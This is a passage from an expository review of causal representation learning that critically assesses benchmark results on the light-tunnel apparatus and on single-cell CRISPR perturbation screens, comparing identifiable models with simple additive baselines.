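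The wider comparison covers eight tasks. The table gives the SHD for Ding and colleagues' method, CausalVAE and ILCM. ILCM comes from the CausalCircuit paper and learns from pairs of pictures before and after an intervention.

| Task | SHD, Ding and colleagues | SHD, CausalVAE | SHD, ILCM | Completed runs, Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes, seven variables | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 of 8 |
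| Dominoes, physical simulation | 0 | 3 | 2 | 7 of 8 |
| Pick-and-place | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 of 8 |
| Balance | 6 | 8 | 4 | 7 of 8 |
| Gears | 7 | 8 | 5 | 8 of 8 |
| Spring | 9 | 11 | 17 | 8 of 8 |
| Seesaw | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 of 8 |
| CausalWorld, robotic manipulation | 4 | 11 | 16 | 7 of 8 |

The method had the lowest SHD in six tasks and recovered the graph exactly in two. The other scores show that finding a graph from pictures remains difficult even with labels. The graphs shown in the paper for Balance and Gears have only four and five arrows. If the comparison used those graphs, a graph with no arrows would have had SHDs of 4 and 5, lower than the method's 6 and 7.

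Ding and colleagues also tested the calibration separately in three runs on the seven-variable scene. It reduced the average error of the readings from 22.4 to 12.9 thousandths and lowered the average error in the predicted effects of interventions in two of the three runs. A simple correction of scale and offset did about as well, with errors in the predicted effects of 4.8 for interventions of ordinary size and 6.7 for larger ones, compared with 5.0 and 6.5 for the more flexible correction.

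Retraining both the decoder and the part of the network that reads the variables gave the most accurate readings, with an error of 11.4. But the errors in the predicted effects were 10.0 and 20.4, at least twice as large. A model can therefore read the variables accurately and still predict the effects of interventions poorly, even when every variable has a label.

Of the 64 planned runs in the wider comparison, 59 finished, but a finished run can still produce a wrong graph. In a related domino test, eight of ten runs produced a graph complete enough for predictions, and one of those eight graphs was wrong. The published prediction errors leave out the queries that a method could not answer, so they measure how accurate its answers are but not how often it can answer. Ding and colleagues state this limit. They have not released their training code, data or trained models, so other researchers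 cannot yet check the results by rerunning the experiments.

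## A test on a physical system with known causes

Unlike most laboratory experiments, the light tunnel has known causes, because a computer sets the three brightnesses R, G and B and the two filter angles θ1 and θ2. Its images come from a real camera rather than a renderer. Gamella and colleagues could therefore test CRL methods on real photographs and score the results against the true settings. They tried three methods, each from a different family, and none recovered all five causes.

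### What the camera and the sensors record

Besides the camera, the tunnel has three light sensors, placed before, between and after the filters. It also has a meter for the current the lamps draw, and a sensor on each filter that turns the filter's angle into a voltage. Only the camera and the third light sensor receive light that has passed through both filters. The cos² rule for the dimming is called Malus' law.

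*The Causal Chambers* (2024), which describes the apparatus, gives a simple model of a photograph. It is a hexagon of uniform colour on a black background, with red, green and blue values of

cos²(θ1 − θ2) × (R, G, B) / 255.

This model turns five settings into only three numbers, so the settings can't be recovered from its output. Lamps at (100, 50, 25) with the filters aligned give the same picture as lamps at (200, 100, 50) with the filters 45 degrees apart, because cos² 45° is one half. Turning both filters together or swapping their angles also leaves the picture unchanged. Letting each colour dim at its own rate makes the model more accurate but still leaves three outputs. In the real photographs, only the halo, a faint detail at the edge of the picture, distinguishes between such settings. The basic assumption that different causes never produce the same measurement therefore depends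 on the halo in this system.

That detail is enough for the supervised model of Gamella and colleagues to predict the settings. After training on 5,000 labelled photographs, it achieved an R² of 0.976 on 500 new ones. For a second set of photographs, taken as a time series, the R² was 0.914.

The photographs also contain noise that varies with the amount of light, so the extension of the theorems to independent noise does not cover them. In their usual setting, the filter sensors give the same digital reading for several neighbouring angles, because the reading changes only once every 0.7 degrees while the motors can move in steps of 0.1 degrees.

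### A simulator as the control

A method might fail on such data for two broad reasons. The first is misspecification, where the identifiability theorem no longer applies and the best-fitting model may be wrong. Fixing this requires different assumptions or a different instrument. The second is optimization failure, where the right model fits best but training doesn't find it. Better engineering might fix this.

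To help tell them apart, Gamella and colleagues built a deterministic simulator of the tunnel. It takes the same settings and returns photographs and sensor readings without noise. For the sensors they used equations from physics and the manufacturers' datasheets. The third light sensor, for example, receives each colour multiplied by

(Tp − Tc) cos²(θ1 − θ2) + Tc,

where Tp and Tc are the shares of that colour that pass when the filters are parallel and crossed. For the photographs they trained a neural network on 108,900 real ones. They then trained each CRL method on real and on simulated data.

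If a method fails only on the real data, the cause must be something the simulator leaves out. If it fails on both, noise cannot be the whole explanation. The control is imperfect, though, because the simulated photographs lack both noise and some of the fine detail in the halo, where the separate angles show up. They also still follow Malus' law, so an assumption that the law violates would fail in both versions.

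The table gives the main results for two of the methods. The multiview method has a separate score for each pair of views, so it needs its own table.

| Method and score | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL, MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive CRL, SHD | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS, average R² for the matching cause | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS, largest R² for a cause that does not match (should be low) | 0.620 | 0.636 |

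### Contrastive CRL fails only on the real photographs

The first method is the classifier of Buchholz and colleagues, whose theorem covers Gaussian latent variables observed through any smooth, noise-free instrument. Gamella and colleagues drew the five settings from a linear causal model with Gaussian noise. They took 10,000 photographs of the undisturbed system and another 10,000 under an intervention on each setting in turn, for a total of 60,000 across six environments.

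The method did fairly well on the simulated photographs, but its MCC on the real ones was 0.285, and a correlation of that size accounts for only about 8% of a variable's variance. The estimated graph was also poor, with an average SHD of 7.6. Gamella and colleagues keep as many estimated arrows as the true graph has and count a reversed arrow as two errors, so every false arrow comes with a missed one. The method therefore missed 3.8 true arrows on average, compared with one on the simulated data.

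Poor optimization alone is an unlikely explanation, because the same training procedure found a much better solution when the photographs were simulated. This suggests misspecification, and Gamella and colleagues suspect the noise, which the theorem excludes. That is plausible, but the simulated halo also lacks detail present in the real one, and noise could make the training problem harder without changing which solution is best. Averaging a hundred tunnel photographs of each setting could help to settle this, because it would cut random noise about tenfold and leave the halo intact. If the MCC then rose towards 0.89, noise would be the cause of the gap between the real and simulated results.

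Tuning did not help. Gamella and colleagues tried 54 combinations of learning rate and penalty weights, with three random seeds each. The average score for the latent variables stayed between 0.18 and 0.36, and the average SHD between 6.0 and 8.7. They also replaced the method's original image encoder with a deeper one, which they found useful.

They also noticed that the method failed whenever the random terms in the causal model had a nonzero mean. This does look like a weakness of the training procedure, because in theory the encoder should be able to subtract such an offset. In a laboratory, nobody would know whether the hidden random terms had mean zero.

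The score of 0.891 on simulated data also needs careful interpretation. Gamella and colleagues describe their interventions as shifts in the mean of the target. If the arrows into the target stayed in place, these interventions would change only the noise, and the theorem would not guarantee recovery. In the lamp example, a method could then return e1 and e2 instead of the causes and still have an MCC of 0.85, because e1 equals Z1 and e2 has a correlation of 0.71 with Z2. A hard intervention that also shifts the mean would avoid this problem. The problem cannot explain the gap between real and simulated photographs, because the design was the same for both.

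### Multiview CRL finds the colours but not the angles

The multiview method, published in 2024 by Yao, Xu, Locatello and colleagues, needs no interventions. It trains one encoder for each view of the same state, so that their encodings match on what the views share. In theory, this gives block recovery, which means that for any pair of views, the shared part of the encoding should contain the causes that affect both views (the content) and nothing about the rest (the style).

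Gamella and colleagues defined four views:

1. the photograph, which depends on all five settings
2. the lamp current and the first two light sensors, which depend only on the colours
3. the sensor on the first filter, which depends only on θ1
4. the sensor on the second filter, which depends only on θ2

The photograph therefore shares the three colours with the second view and one angle with each of the others. They pooled all 60,000 observations from the contrastive experiment's design. As in the original paper, they specified in advance which of the method's outputs should hold the shared content.

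The score is the R² of a flexible predictor of each true setting, averaged over the two encoders in a pair. The table shows results for one configuration from the hyperparameter search, with the same batch size and learning rate as the main experiment and three random seeds.

| Views paired with the photograph | Shared causes | R | G | B | θ1 | θ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current and light sensors | R, G, B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
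| First filter sensor | θ1 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Second filter sensor | θ2 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.48 |

The method recovered the colours reasonably well, which is the study's only success. The score of 0.64 for θ2 in the first row is weak evidence that it failed to keep the angle out. Gamella and colleagues conclude from the small gaps between content and style that the method does not separate the two. But they programmed the settings to depend on one another, so even a perfect record of the colours would predict the angles to some extent, as they acknowledge. Yao and colleagues cite the light-tunnel study when they warn against using R² as a measure of identifiability. The missing baseline could easily be computed by predicting θ2 from the true values of R, G and B. If that R² were also about 0.64, the first row would contain no evidence of leakage.

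Correlation between the settings cannot explain the scores in the other two rows, where the shared angle should score close to 1. In this run, θ2 was easier to predict from the encoding meant for the colours than from the encoding meant for θ2.

The average R² for θ1 was 0.30, which the faint halo alone cannot explain. The filter sensor supplies a single number that is almost exactly linear in the angle. An encoder that passed this number on unchanged would have an R² near 1, so the average over the pair would be about 0.5 even if the photograph's encoder had learned nothing. Training must therefore also have degraded the sensor's nearly perfect information about the angle.

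Gamella and colleagues saw no marked drop in performance from simulated to real data, so noise is not the main problem. The encoders are also large enough, because when trained with labels, the same image encoder recovered the angles with an R² of 0.993, and the encoders for the filter sensors reached 0.998. Gamella and colleagues hypothesize that the image encoder fails to learn the angles' subtle effect on the image, while the colours are easy because a photograph has separate red, green and blue channels. These results favour an optimization failure, in which the encoders can represent the right answer but training does not lead them to it.

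### CITRIS fails on both

CITRIS, the method for image sequences with known intervention targets, also requires that causes act only on later time steps. Gamella and colleagues programmed a process that meets this requirement. The red brightness and θ1 drift at random, green moves towards the previous value of red, and blue moves towards the previous value of green. The second filter turns towards the first when blue is brighter than red, and away from it otherwise. In 70% of the steps, the computer also picks one of the five settings and gives it a random value. They recorded 100,000 steps and trained on the first 80,000.

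The method sorts its 16 outputs into groups, one for each cause and one for leftovers. If it works, each group predicts its own cause and no other. On real data, the average R² for the matching cause was 0.092, with a standard deviation of 0.056 over five runs. On simulated data it was 0.120 ± 0.068, so the difference is well within the variation between runs. Rank correlations were also similar, at 0.23 on real data and 0.25 on simulated data.

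At least one cause could be predicted fairly well, with an R² of about 0.62, from a group of outputs that was not assigned to it. For the multiview method, such a score might only reflect links between the causes, but here Gamella and colleagues tested on 1,000 independent states, so such links can't explain it. The encoder had learned something about the settings but represented it in the wrong group of outputs.

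Noise is an unlikely cause, since the failure was just as bad without it and the theory behind CITRIS allows for noisy measurements. The labels for the intervention targets were correct, and a supervised model could predict the settings from the photographs. CITRIS had also done well on several synthetic datasets that are visually more complex than the tunnel. An optimization failure is again the most natural explanation, though it could start in almost any of the method's many parts. Gamella and colleagues suggest that one weak module, such as an encoder that represents a single variable poorly, may make the others perform worse, but they could not find the exact reason.

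The original experiments chose among trained models using an extra score that requires the true latent values. Gamella and colleagues used the ordinary training loss instead, because a real application would not have those values. They checked the scores at intermediate stages of training and found no sign that this change had made them pick a bad model. They also tried a different prior, fewer outputs, a fixed assignment of outputs to causes and twice as many passes through the data, but none of these improved the result. In a search over 18 settings, training diverged in four, and the best average R² for the matching cause was 0.19.

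That best score came from a run with the same number of outputs, batch size and learning rate as the main experiment, where the score was half as high. The largest mismatched score was also very different, 0.21 instead of 0.62. Both results are clear failures, but the difference between them is a reason not to give the exact values much weight.

### How far to trust the diagnosis

A method can fail because someone other than its inventor ran it badly. To guard against this, Gamella and colleagues used the original code, kept almost all the original settings, and did preliminary runs on the original kinds of synthetic data. Simon Buchholz and Dingling Yao helped with the implementations of their own methods. These checks make a simple coding mistake an unlikely explanation for the failures, but they don't rule out that some untried architecture or training schedule would succeed.

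The simulator also doesn't fully separate misspecification from bad optimization. A more direct test would be to train an encoder with labels, since the true settings are known, then use it as the starting point for a CRL method and continue training without labels. If the training loss at this starting point is lower than the loss of the solution the method found by itself, the method missed a better solution, which is an optimization failure. If training instead moves away from the true settings and the loss keeps falling, a wrong solution has a lower loss than the correct one, and the problem is misspecification or a lack of identifiability. Buchholz and Schölkopf used the same idea when they started an autoencoder at the correct solution and found that training moved it away.

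### What the corrected version claims

Gamella and colleagues made a stronger claim in the version they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025. According to its abstract, the tunnel satisfies "the core assumptions of CRL", the methods "are expected to work" there, and they "all fail to recover" the causes. The team issued errata after discussions with Locatello and colleagues. According to the latest abstract, the system satisfies "the basic problem setup of CRL", and the methods fail to recover the causes "consistently".

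Both changes matter. The tunnel has the basic features of the problem, a few causes and an instrument that mixes them, but each theorem adds its own conditions. Contrastive CRL assumes an instrument without noise, so its failure on noisy photographs does not contradict its theorem, but it does show that the theorem's conditions exclude an ordinary camera. The word "consistently" allows for the multiview method's success with the colours. The main text of the latest version is worded less cautiously. It still says that the system satisfies the core assumptions, and it calls every result except one part of the multiview experiment a catastrophic failure. The team's summary for general readers, on the conference website, says that none of the methods passes the check.

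The practical conclusion mostly holds after the corrections. Someone who photographed an unfamiliar optical system and ran any of these three methods would not have recovered the five causes. But the corrections make this failure weaker evidence of a fault in the theory.

### What the tunnel can and cannot test

Only the path from the tunnel's settings to its measurements is physical. A computer program draws the settings from a causal graph that the researchers chose, as in a synthetic experiment, and each intervention changes exactly the setting it is meant to change. Nothing in the apparatus itself makes green light depend on red light or one filter follow the other. The tunnel therefore tests assumptions about the mixing function and the noise, but it provides little evidence about whether natural mechanisms stay fixed when one of them changes, or whether real interventions have a single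 target. These last two assumptions may well be the first to fail in a cell.

In those respects the tunnel is easier than most laboratories, and Gamella and colleagues stress that success on it would not guarantee success on more complex systems. They take failure on it as a warning about such systems. That seems right for failures due to noise, which every instrument has. It is less clear for failures due to the angles, because a method that fails on the halo could still work on a system whose causes each leave an obvious trace in the data. For CITRIS, Gamella and colleagues suggest a simpler test in which only the three colours vary. It would be worth running this test with all three methods to see whether they can handle a real camera when the optics are nearly linear.

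Another limit is that the study tested only three methods, each representing a family. It did not include the score-based algorithms of Varıcı and colleagues or the polynomial decoders of Ahuja and colleagues. The polynomial approach would have difficulty here because overexposure puts a sharp corner in the camera's response, which no polynomial can reproduce exactly.

### Later work with the tunnel

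The photographs, sensor readings and code are public, and several papers from 2026 use the tunnel. None of the papers discussed below recovers the five settings from unlabelled photographs, and most start from the variables that CRL would have to find.

Four of them study causal discovery, where the settings and sensor readings are columns in a table and only the arrows are missing. This is hard even without a mixing function to undo. In *CausalArena* (2026), GIES, an established algorithm that uses data from interventions, found 72% of the arrows but also drew many false ones. Its SHD was 71, worse than the 57 that a graph with no arrows would have scored. *EML-CD* (2026) considers a subset of six variables governed by Malus' law. Its basic model adds a separate contribution from each cause, which does not suit a law that depends on the difference between two angles. A version that allows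 pairs of causes to interact and uses interventions to discard doubtful arrows found two of the six true arrows and no false ones.

The other two discovery papers each train one large model on many synthetic causal systems and then apply it to new data. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong performance on the tunnel's measured variables. *FoundCause* (2026) uses 20 recorded variables from the tunnel and leaves out the camera images, although it is designed for data with some hidden common causes, which sounds closer to CRL.

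A second group of papers uses the tunnel to study prediction when conditions change. *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) trains classifiers in two environments and tests them in a third, and *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) works with 17 numerical variables. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) instead uses photographs, passing them through CLIP, a network pretrained on pictures and captions, and fitting linear predictors to the result. Fitting these predictors requires labels, so this approach is closer to the supervised check of Gamella and colleagues than to CRL.

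In *CIDER-FM*, Gao, Reuter and colleagues (2026) predict the effect of intervening on one variable from experiments on others. They test their model on data from the Causal Chambers, the family of devices that includes the tunnel. The variables are again measured.

*Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) works in the opposite direction from CRL, predicting the photograph from the five known settings. It uses 6,000 training pairs and starts from a physical model of the filters. If such a model reproduced the halo more faithfully than the simulator of Gamella and colleagues, it could provide a cleaner control. Researchers could then gradually add realistic noise to its pictures and find the noise level at which contrastive CRL stops working.

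## Tests on real experiments whose hidden causes are unknown

In the light tunnel, a computer sets all the causes, so they are known. When biologists perturb a cell, they know which gene they targeted, but not which hidden variables changed or even how many there are.

Many of these experiments combine CRISPR with single-cell RNA sequencing. CRISPR uses a short guide molecule to find a chosen gene and then disables, dampens or boosts it, depending on the version. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA copies of thousands of genes in each cell, which shows roughly how active each gene was. In a screen called Perturb-seq, researchers give many different guides to a large population of cells, then identify the guide and measure the gene activity in each cell.

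Several CRL papers use a screen of human leukaemia cells that Norman and colleagues published in 2019. The version prepared for *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (Zhang, Squires and colleagues, 2023) has 8,907 undisturbed cells and 99,590 cells in which CRISPR boosted one or two of 105 genes. The boosted cells form 105 single-gene environments and 112 two-gene environments, each with 50 to 2,000 cells. The measurement X is the activity of 5,000 genes. The latent variables would be the cell's "programs", groups of genes that act together.

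### How the cells depart from the theorems

A guide may work in some cells and fail in others. Suppose it replaces the mechanism of Z1 completely in a share w of the cells, whatever their state, and does nothing in the rest. Only one factor of the joint distribution differs between the two groups, so the mixed dataset has the mechanism

w × p̃1(z1) + (1 − w) × p1(z1 | causes of z1)

for Z1 and the usual mechanisms for everything else. An unreliable hard intervention is therefore a soft intervention on the same variable. Theorems for soft interventions can cover this case, but not if they also assume Gaussian noise, because the mixture is generally not Gaussian.

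The assumption that each intervention has a single target is harder to defend. Even a guide that targets only one gene may affect several programs, because a gene can take part in more than one. In *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Purely Observational Data*, Welch, Zhang and Uhler (2024) call it debatable whether researchers can reasonably assume interventions on single latent factors.

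A screen also leaves many latent variables unperturbed. In *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) count about 284 distinct perturbations in the Norman data, but 19,264 measured genes. They argue that most of the variation between cells is background that no guide affects.

Measurement noise is unavoidable because genes switch on and off in bursts and sequencing adds technical variation. Two cells in the same state can therefore give different counts, so X = f(Z) does not hold.

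Finally, sequencing destroys the cell, so nobody can measure the same cell before and after a perturbation. The main theorems about interventions need only the distribution in each environment, but 50 to 2,000 cells give a rough estimate of a distribution over 5,000 genes. Buchholz and colleagues used 10,000 samples per environment to recover ten latent variables from noise-free simulations.

### Training on single genes and predicting pairs

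The theorem of Zhang and colleagues suits such data better than most. It allows soft interventions and does not need two measurements of the same cell. The learner need not know the number of latent variables or which interventions share a target. However, each intervention must have a single target, every latent variable must be targeted at least once, and the mixing function must be a polynomial. The undisturbed data then determine the latent variables up to an affine map, by the argument of Ahuja and colleagues.

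The next step in the proof is to search for a weighted sum of the estimates whose distribution changes only under interventions on one particular target. Such a sum must be a variable without causes, up to scale and a shift. Repeating the search among the remaining variables shows which ones are ancestors of which.

This works only if no other variable can cancel the effect of an intervention. If the two lamps follow Z2 = Z1 + e2, an intervention that raises the mean of Z1 by one also raises the mean of Z2 by one, but leaves Z2 − Z1 unchanged. The learner could then mistake Z2 − Z1 for a variable without causes and reverse the arrow. If instead Z2 = Z1² + e2 and the intervention raises the variance of Z1 from 1 to 4, the mean of Z2 + cZ1 rises from 1 to 4 for every c, so adding a multiple of Z1 cannot cancel the effect. Zhang and colleagues assume that cancellation does not occur, and show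 that many nonlinear models satisfy this assumption. With a further condition on the arrows, they identify the exact graph, although each estimated variable may still contain some of its causes, as is usual with soft interventions.

The model can also predict the results of experiments that nobody has run. If one intervention replaces the mechanism of Z1 and another replaces the mechanism of Z2, replacing the two corresponding factors in the product gives the distribution under both interventions.

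To learn such a model, Zhang and colleagues built an autoencoder, the discrepancy-VAE:

1. An encoder turns an undisturbed cell into a list of random terms.
2. A causal layer turns these terms into latent variables, adding a shift to the variable that the chosen intervention targets.
3. A decoder turns the latent variables into gene activity. The result is a "virtual" cell, an estimate of how the undisturbed cell would have looked after the perturbation.
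4. Training compares the population of virtual cells with the real perturbed cells, using a distance between distributions called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A penalty discourages unnecessary arrows.

They trained it on the undisturbed cells and the single-gene perturbations, and kept all 112 two-gene perturbations for testing. The R² between predicted and observed average activity was 0.99 for single-gene perturbations and 0.98 for pairs. For the 20 genes that responded most, it was 0.95 for single-gene perturbations and 0.88 for pairs.

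A high R² across all genes is easy to get, because average activity differs far more between genes than a perturbation changes it. Suppose average activity has a variance of 1 across genes, and a perturbation changes these averages by amounts with a variance of 0.01. A model that predicted no effect would still have an R² of about 0.99. The figures for the most responsive genes are therefore more informative.

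The experiment also departs from the theorem in two ways. First, the proof requires at least as many measurements as the mixing polynomial has terms. With 105 latent variables, a polynomial of degree two has more than 5,600 terms, but there were only 5,000 genes, so the proof covers this model only if the mixing is linear. Second, and more seriously, the causal layer was linear and the interventions were shifts, the combination that allows cancellation in the lamp example. Such shifts change only the noise of their targets, so any graph, even one without arrows, can fit the data equally well, as in the counterexample of Buchholz and colleagues.

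A control experiment in the same paper is consistent with this. When Zhang and colleagues removed the causal layer and retrained the model, the MMD (lower is better) rose from 0.324 to 0.348 for single genes and fell from 0.432 to 0.427 for pairs. The causal layer therefore made little difference to the predictions, and the model did slightly better without it on new combinations, where the layer should have helped most.

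### How a model with the wrong variables can predict well

The two lamps show how accurate predictions can come from wrong latent variables. Suppose one experiment raises the mean of Z1 by a, and another raises the mean of e2 by b. Under Model A, where the first lamp affects the second, doing both gives the readings

X1 = e1 + a and X2 = e1 + e2 + a + b.

Model B, where the lamps are independent and the second sensor picks up stray light, predicts the same readings. The two models also predict the same readings for the undisturbed system and for each experiment alone. If Model A is true, a researcher who fitted Model B to the single experiments would still predict the combination perfectly, even though their model has the wrong second variable and no arrow. A test that uses only shifts can't reveal this mistake, but a hard intervention on Z2 would, as before.

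We don't need latent variables if we only want to predict averages. The first experiment changes the average readings by (a, a) and the second by (0, b). Their sum, (a, a + b), is the effect of doing both.

Predictions can still rule out some wrong models. Zhang and colleagues simulated five latent variables and trained their model with either the correct intervention targets or a badly scrambled list. On single interventions, the scrambled version did about as well (MMD 0.041) as the correct one (0.047). On pairs, it did much worse (0.119 compared with 0.041). Its graph was also less accurate, with an SHD of 11 compared with 2. New combinations can therefore reveal errors that new cells from familiar experiments do not. But this simulation had a known answer, and good predictions for pairs would not have excluded rivals like Model B.

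### Separating the response from the background

Other models restrict what a perturbation can do. In sVAE+ (Lopez and colleagues, 2022), each perturbation changes the behaviour of only a few latent variables. SAMS-VAE (Bereket and Karaletsos, 2023) represents each perturbation as a sparse shift added to the cell's latent state, so it can predict the effect of perturbing two genes together by adding both shifts.

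Jiang and colleagues instead divide the latent variables into a responsive block, which perturbations change, and a background block, which they leave alone. Their model is called PerturbedVAE. They prove that the responsive variables can be recovered up to order and scale, and the background as a block up to an affine map. The mixing function can be any smooth invertible function, but the mechanisms must be linear with Gaussian noise. The other main conditions are:

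- With d responsive variables, there must be 2d perturbed environments besides the undisturbed one, and the noise means and variances must change across them in linearly independent ways.
- For each responsive variable, some environment must remove the influence of all its causes.
- The encoder must give the same background estimate to a perturbed cell and an undisturbed cell that share the same background.

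The screen has 105 single-gene perturbations, more than the 40 perturbed environments required by the best version of the model, which has 20 responsive variables. The condition on causes is more doubtful. Zhang and colleagues modelled the perturbations in the same CRISPR experiment as shifts that leave every dependence in place, so the two papers' assumptions about what the guides do are incompatible. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions generally cannot be tested in real biological data.

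The background condition is also hard to meet. Since no cell is measured twice, Jiang and colleagues pair each perturbed cell with an unperturbed control cell and penalize any difference between the two background estimates. Because the paired cells are unrelated, the penalty can be zero for every pair only if all cells get the same estimate, which would contain no information about the background. The model also has to reproduce the gene activity, so training settles on a compromise that does not meet the condition in the proof.

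The paper's only test of recovery is a simulation with four responsive variables, seven background variables and 500 measurements. The penalty raised the R² of the background block from 0.66 to 0.97, which is good evidence of block recovery. The MCC of the responsive variables rose from 0.81 to 0.86, which is weaker evidence of element-wise recovery because even the mixed encoder in the earlier two-variable example reached 0.89 with independent variables.

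The hidden causes in the Norman data are unknown, so Jiang and colleagues compare the models' predictions instead of how well they recover those causes. The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE) for models with 105 latent variables. SENA is a variant of the discrepancy-VAE that ties its latent variables to known biological pathways.

| Model | RMSE, single genes | RMSE, pairs |
|---|---|---|
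| SENA | 0.584 | 0.848 |
| Discrepancy-VAE | 0.556 | 0.608 |
| sVAE+ | 0.500 | 0.566 |
| SAMS-VAE | 0.412 | 0.463 |
| PerturbedVAE without the background penalty | 0.408 | 0.463 |
| PerturbedVAE | 0.400 | 0.447 |

PerturbedVAE had the lowest error, and most of its lead over SAMS-VAE came from the penalty. It also beat four foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad collections of cells. Their errors on pairs ranged from 0.498 to 0.613. Three simple methods did slightly better than the foundation models. The best of the three, which predicts from the most similar training examples, had an error of 0.489.

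Jiang and colleagues also tested the latent causal models on a screen that Replogle and colleagues published in 2022. PerturbedVAE ranked first again, but its predicted changes had a correlation of only 0.19 with the observed ones, even though its training data included the same perturbations. The correlation was 0.16 for SAMS-VAE and 0.06 for the discrepancy-VAE. With correlations this low, the ranking is weak evidence that any of these models recovered the cell's programs.

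### Adding up the single effects

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders showed in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (2025) that the models they tested did not predict better than the sum of two single effects. According to Jiang and colleagues, the benchmark included several foundation models and GEARS, a neural network that uses known relationships between genes. No theorem shows that these models recover latent causes, so the result leaves open whether an identifiable model would do better.

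Jiang and colleagues make such a comparison in their appendix. All three methods in the table below predict pairs of genes from single-gene experiments, and the scores cover all 5,000 genes.

| Score | Sum of single effects | PerturbedVAE | GEARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between predicted and observed changes | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| RMSE of average activity | 0.089 | 0.129 | 0.151 |
| RMSE per cell | 0.442 | 0.449 | 0.586 |

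The simple sum beats the identifiable model on all three scores. The gap looks small in the last row because cells with the same perturbation differ from one another, and predicting their average leaves that variation in the error. The figures imply that even a perfect prediction of every average would leave an error of about 0.43 per cell. When predicting the averages, PerturbedVAE's error is about 45% larger than the sum's.

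Jiang and colleagues put more weight on R², which favours their model (0.98 per cell, compared with a negative value for the sum). But under the usual definition, a lower error on the same data means a higher R², so the two R² values can't be measuring the same thing. The errors and the correlation are more reliable.

Results are similar in other benchmarks of models without an identifiability theorem. Jiang and colleagues cite Csendes and colleagues (2025), who found that foundation models do not consistently outperform simple baselines. They also cite Bendidi and colleagues (2024), who found that a linear summary of the data followed by a linear predictor can be competitive.

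If its assumptions are true, the data are unlimited and training succeeds, an identifiable model should predict pairs at least as well as the sum does. Worse predictions are therefore evidence that the fitted model is wrong somewhere, but the theorem may still be true, and the error may come from the small samples or the training.

Jiang and colleagues reply that effects will not always be additive, and that their model can still be used when genes interact. That is reasonable, but the average over all pairs is a poor test of this claim, because most pairs seem to be nearly additive. Scoring the pairs whose combined effect is furthest from the sum would be a better test. Zhang and colleagues found that their model predicted some pairs accurately, such as SET with IRF1, but failed on others, such as ETS2 with DUSP9. They suggest that the genes in the failed pairs may interact.

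### Predicting a knockout over several days

*Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* shares many authors with PerturbedVAE and adds time to the model. Each latent variable depends on earlier values of its causes, and the variables are again divided into a responsive block and a background block. The theorem shows that two perturbed environments per responsive variable are enough to recover the blocks, up to the same ambiguities as before.

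The theorem also assumes that the learner knows how a measurement at one time depends on the previous measurement of the same system. Sequencing can't provide this, because each cell is measured at only one time. Instead, the researchers pair randomly chosen cells from successive time points. These pairs show how the population changes but not how any individual cell does, so the real data do not satisfy this assumption.

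The only evidence of recovery comes from rendered scenes, where the same object does appear at successive times. The R² was 0.96 for the responsive factors and 0.998 for the background. The researchers computed these scores by training a flexible network to predict the true factors from both learned blocks together. This tests whether the encoder kept the information, but not whether it separated the variables as the theorem guarantees.

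The main real dataset has 25,293 human stem cells, 23 gene knockouts and four time points. The model predicted the effects of each knockout after training on the other 22. For the genes that responded most, its predicted changes had a correlation of 0.69 with the observed ones, compared with 0.62 for SAMS-VAE and 0.51 for UCE, a foundation model. Across all genes, UCE had the lowest error, 0.056 compared with 0.086. ElasticNet, a linear method, and the new model were about equally good at picking out the most responsive genes, scoring 0.625 and 0.617 on a scale from 0 to 1.

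On a second dataset, with only five perturbed genes, the new model no longer outperformed SAMS-VAE. The correlations were 0.751 for the new model and 0.753 for SAMS-VAE, a difference well within the variation between runs. ElasticNet had a lower correlation, 0.735, but was better at identifying responsive genes.

It is also unclear why the model can predict an unseen knockout at all. The theorem treats each perturbation as a label, so the effect of one that never appears in training is unknown. Jiang and colleagues say of their own model that prediction for unseen genes is "statistically underdetermined" without extra information about the gene. The model may succeed because many knockouts disturb a cell in similar ways. A simple test would be to compare its predictions with the average effect of the 22 training knockouts, but the published comparison does not include that baseline.

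### Checking arrows against known biology

Researchers can also compare a learned graph with published biology. Zhang and colleagues reduced the number of latent variables until each had at least one perturbed gene assigned to it, which left seven groups. They then trained the model several times and kept the graph with the fewest arrows. In that graph, an arrow runs from DUSP9's group to the group containing both MAPK1 and ETS2. This matches findings by Norman and colleagues for both genes, but the two matches are not independent because they come from the same arrow. ETS2 and DUSP9 are also the pair whose combined effect the larger version of the model failed to predict.

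Jiang and colleagues obtained six programs from the same screen and named several arrows that agree with the literature, such as one from TP73 to CDKN1A. The program with TP73 contains 13 of the perturbed genes and the one with CDKN1A contains 27, so one arrow between them covers 351 pairs of genes. A search of 351 pairs for a known relationship has a good chance of finding one even if the arrow is wrong. Jiang and colleagues present the comparison with the literature as a plausibility check, not a full validation.

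Both graphs have an arrow from DUSP9 to a group that contains MAPK1 and ETS2. This agreement is mildly encouraging because the models differ, but both use the same cells and so share any bias in them. To make the literature check more convincing, researchers could shuffle the genes among the programs many times and count how often the shuffled graphs match known biology as well as the originals do.

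### A treatment effect that people can check

A randomized experiment with human labels offers a firmer test, because it gives the correct value of at least one causal quantity. The ant videos used earlier to test T-MEX come from such an experiment, ISTAnt, which Cadei and colleagues published as a benchmark in 2024. The aim is to find out how exposure to a chemical changes the ants' grooming. People label some video frames, and a classifier labels the rest. Cadei and colleagues noted that existing multiview and interventional CRL methods could not be applied directly, because the methods' assumptions did not match the experiment.

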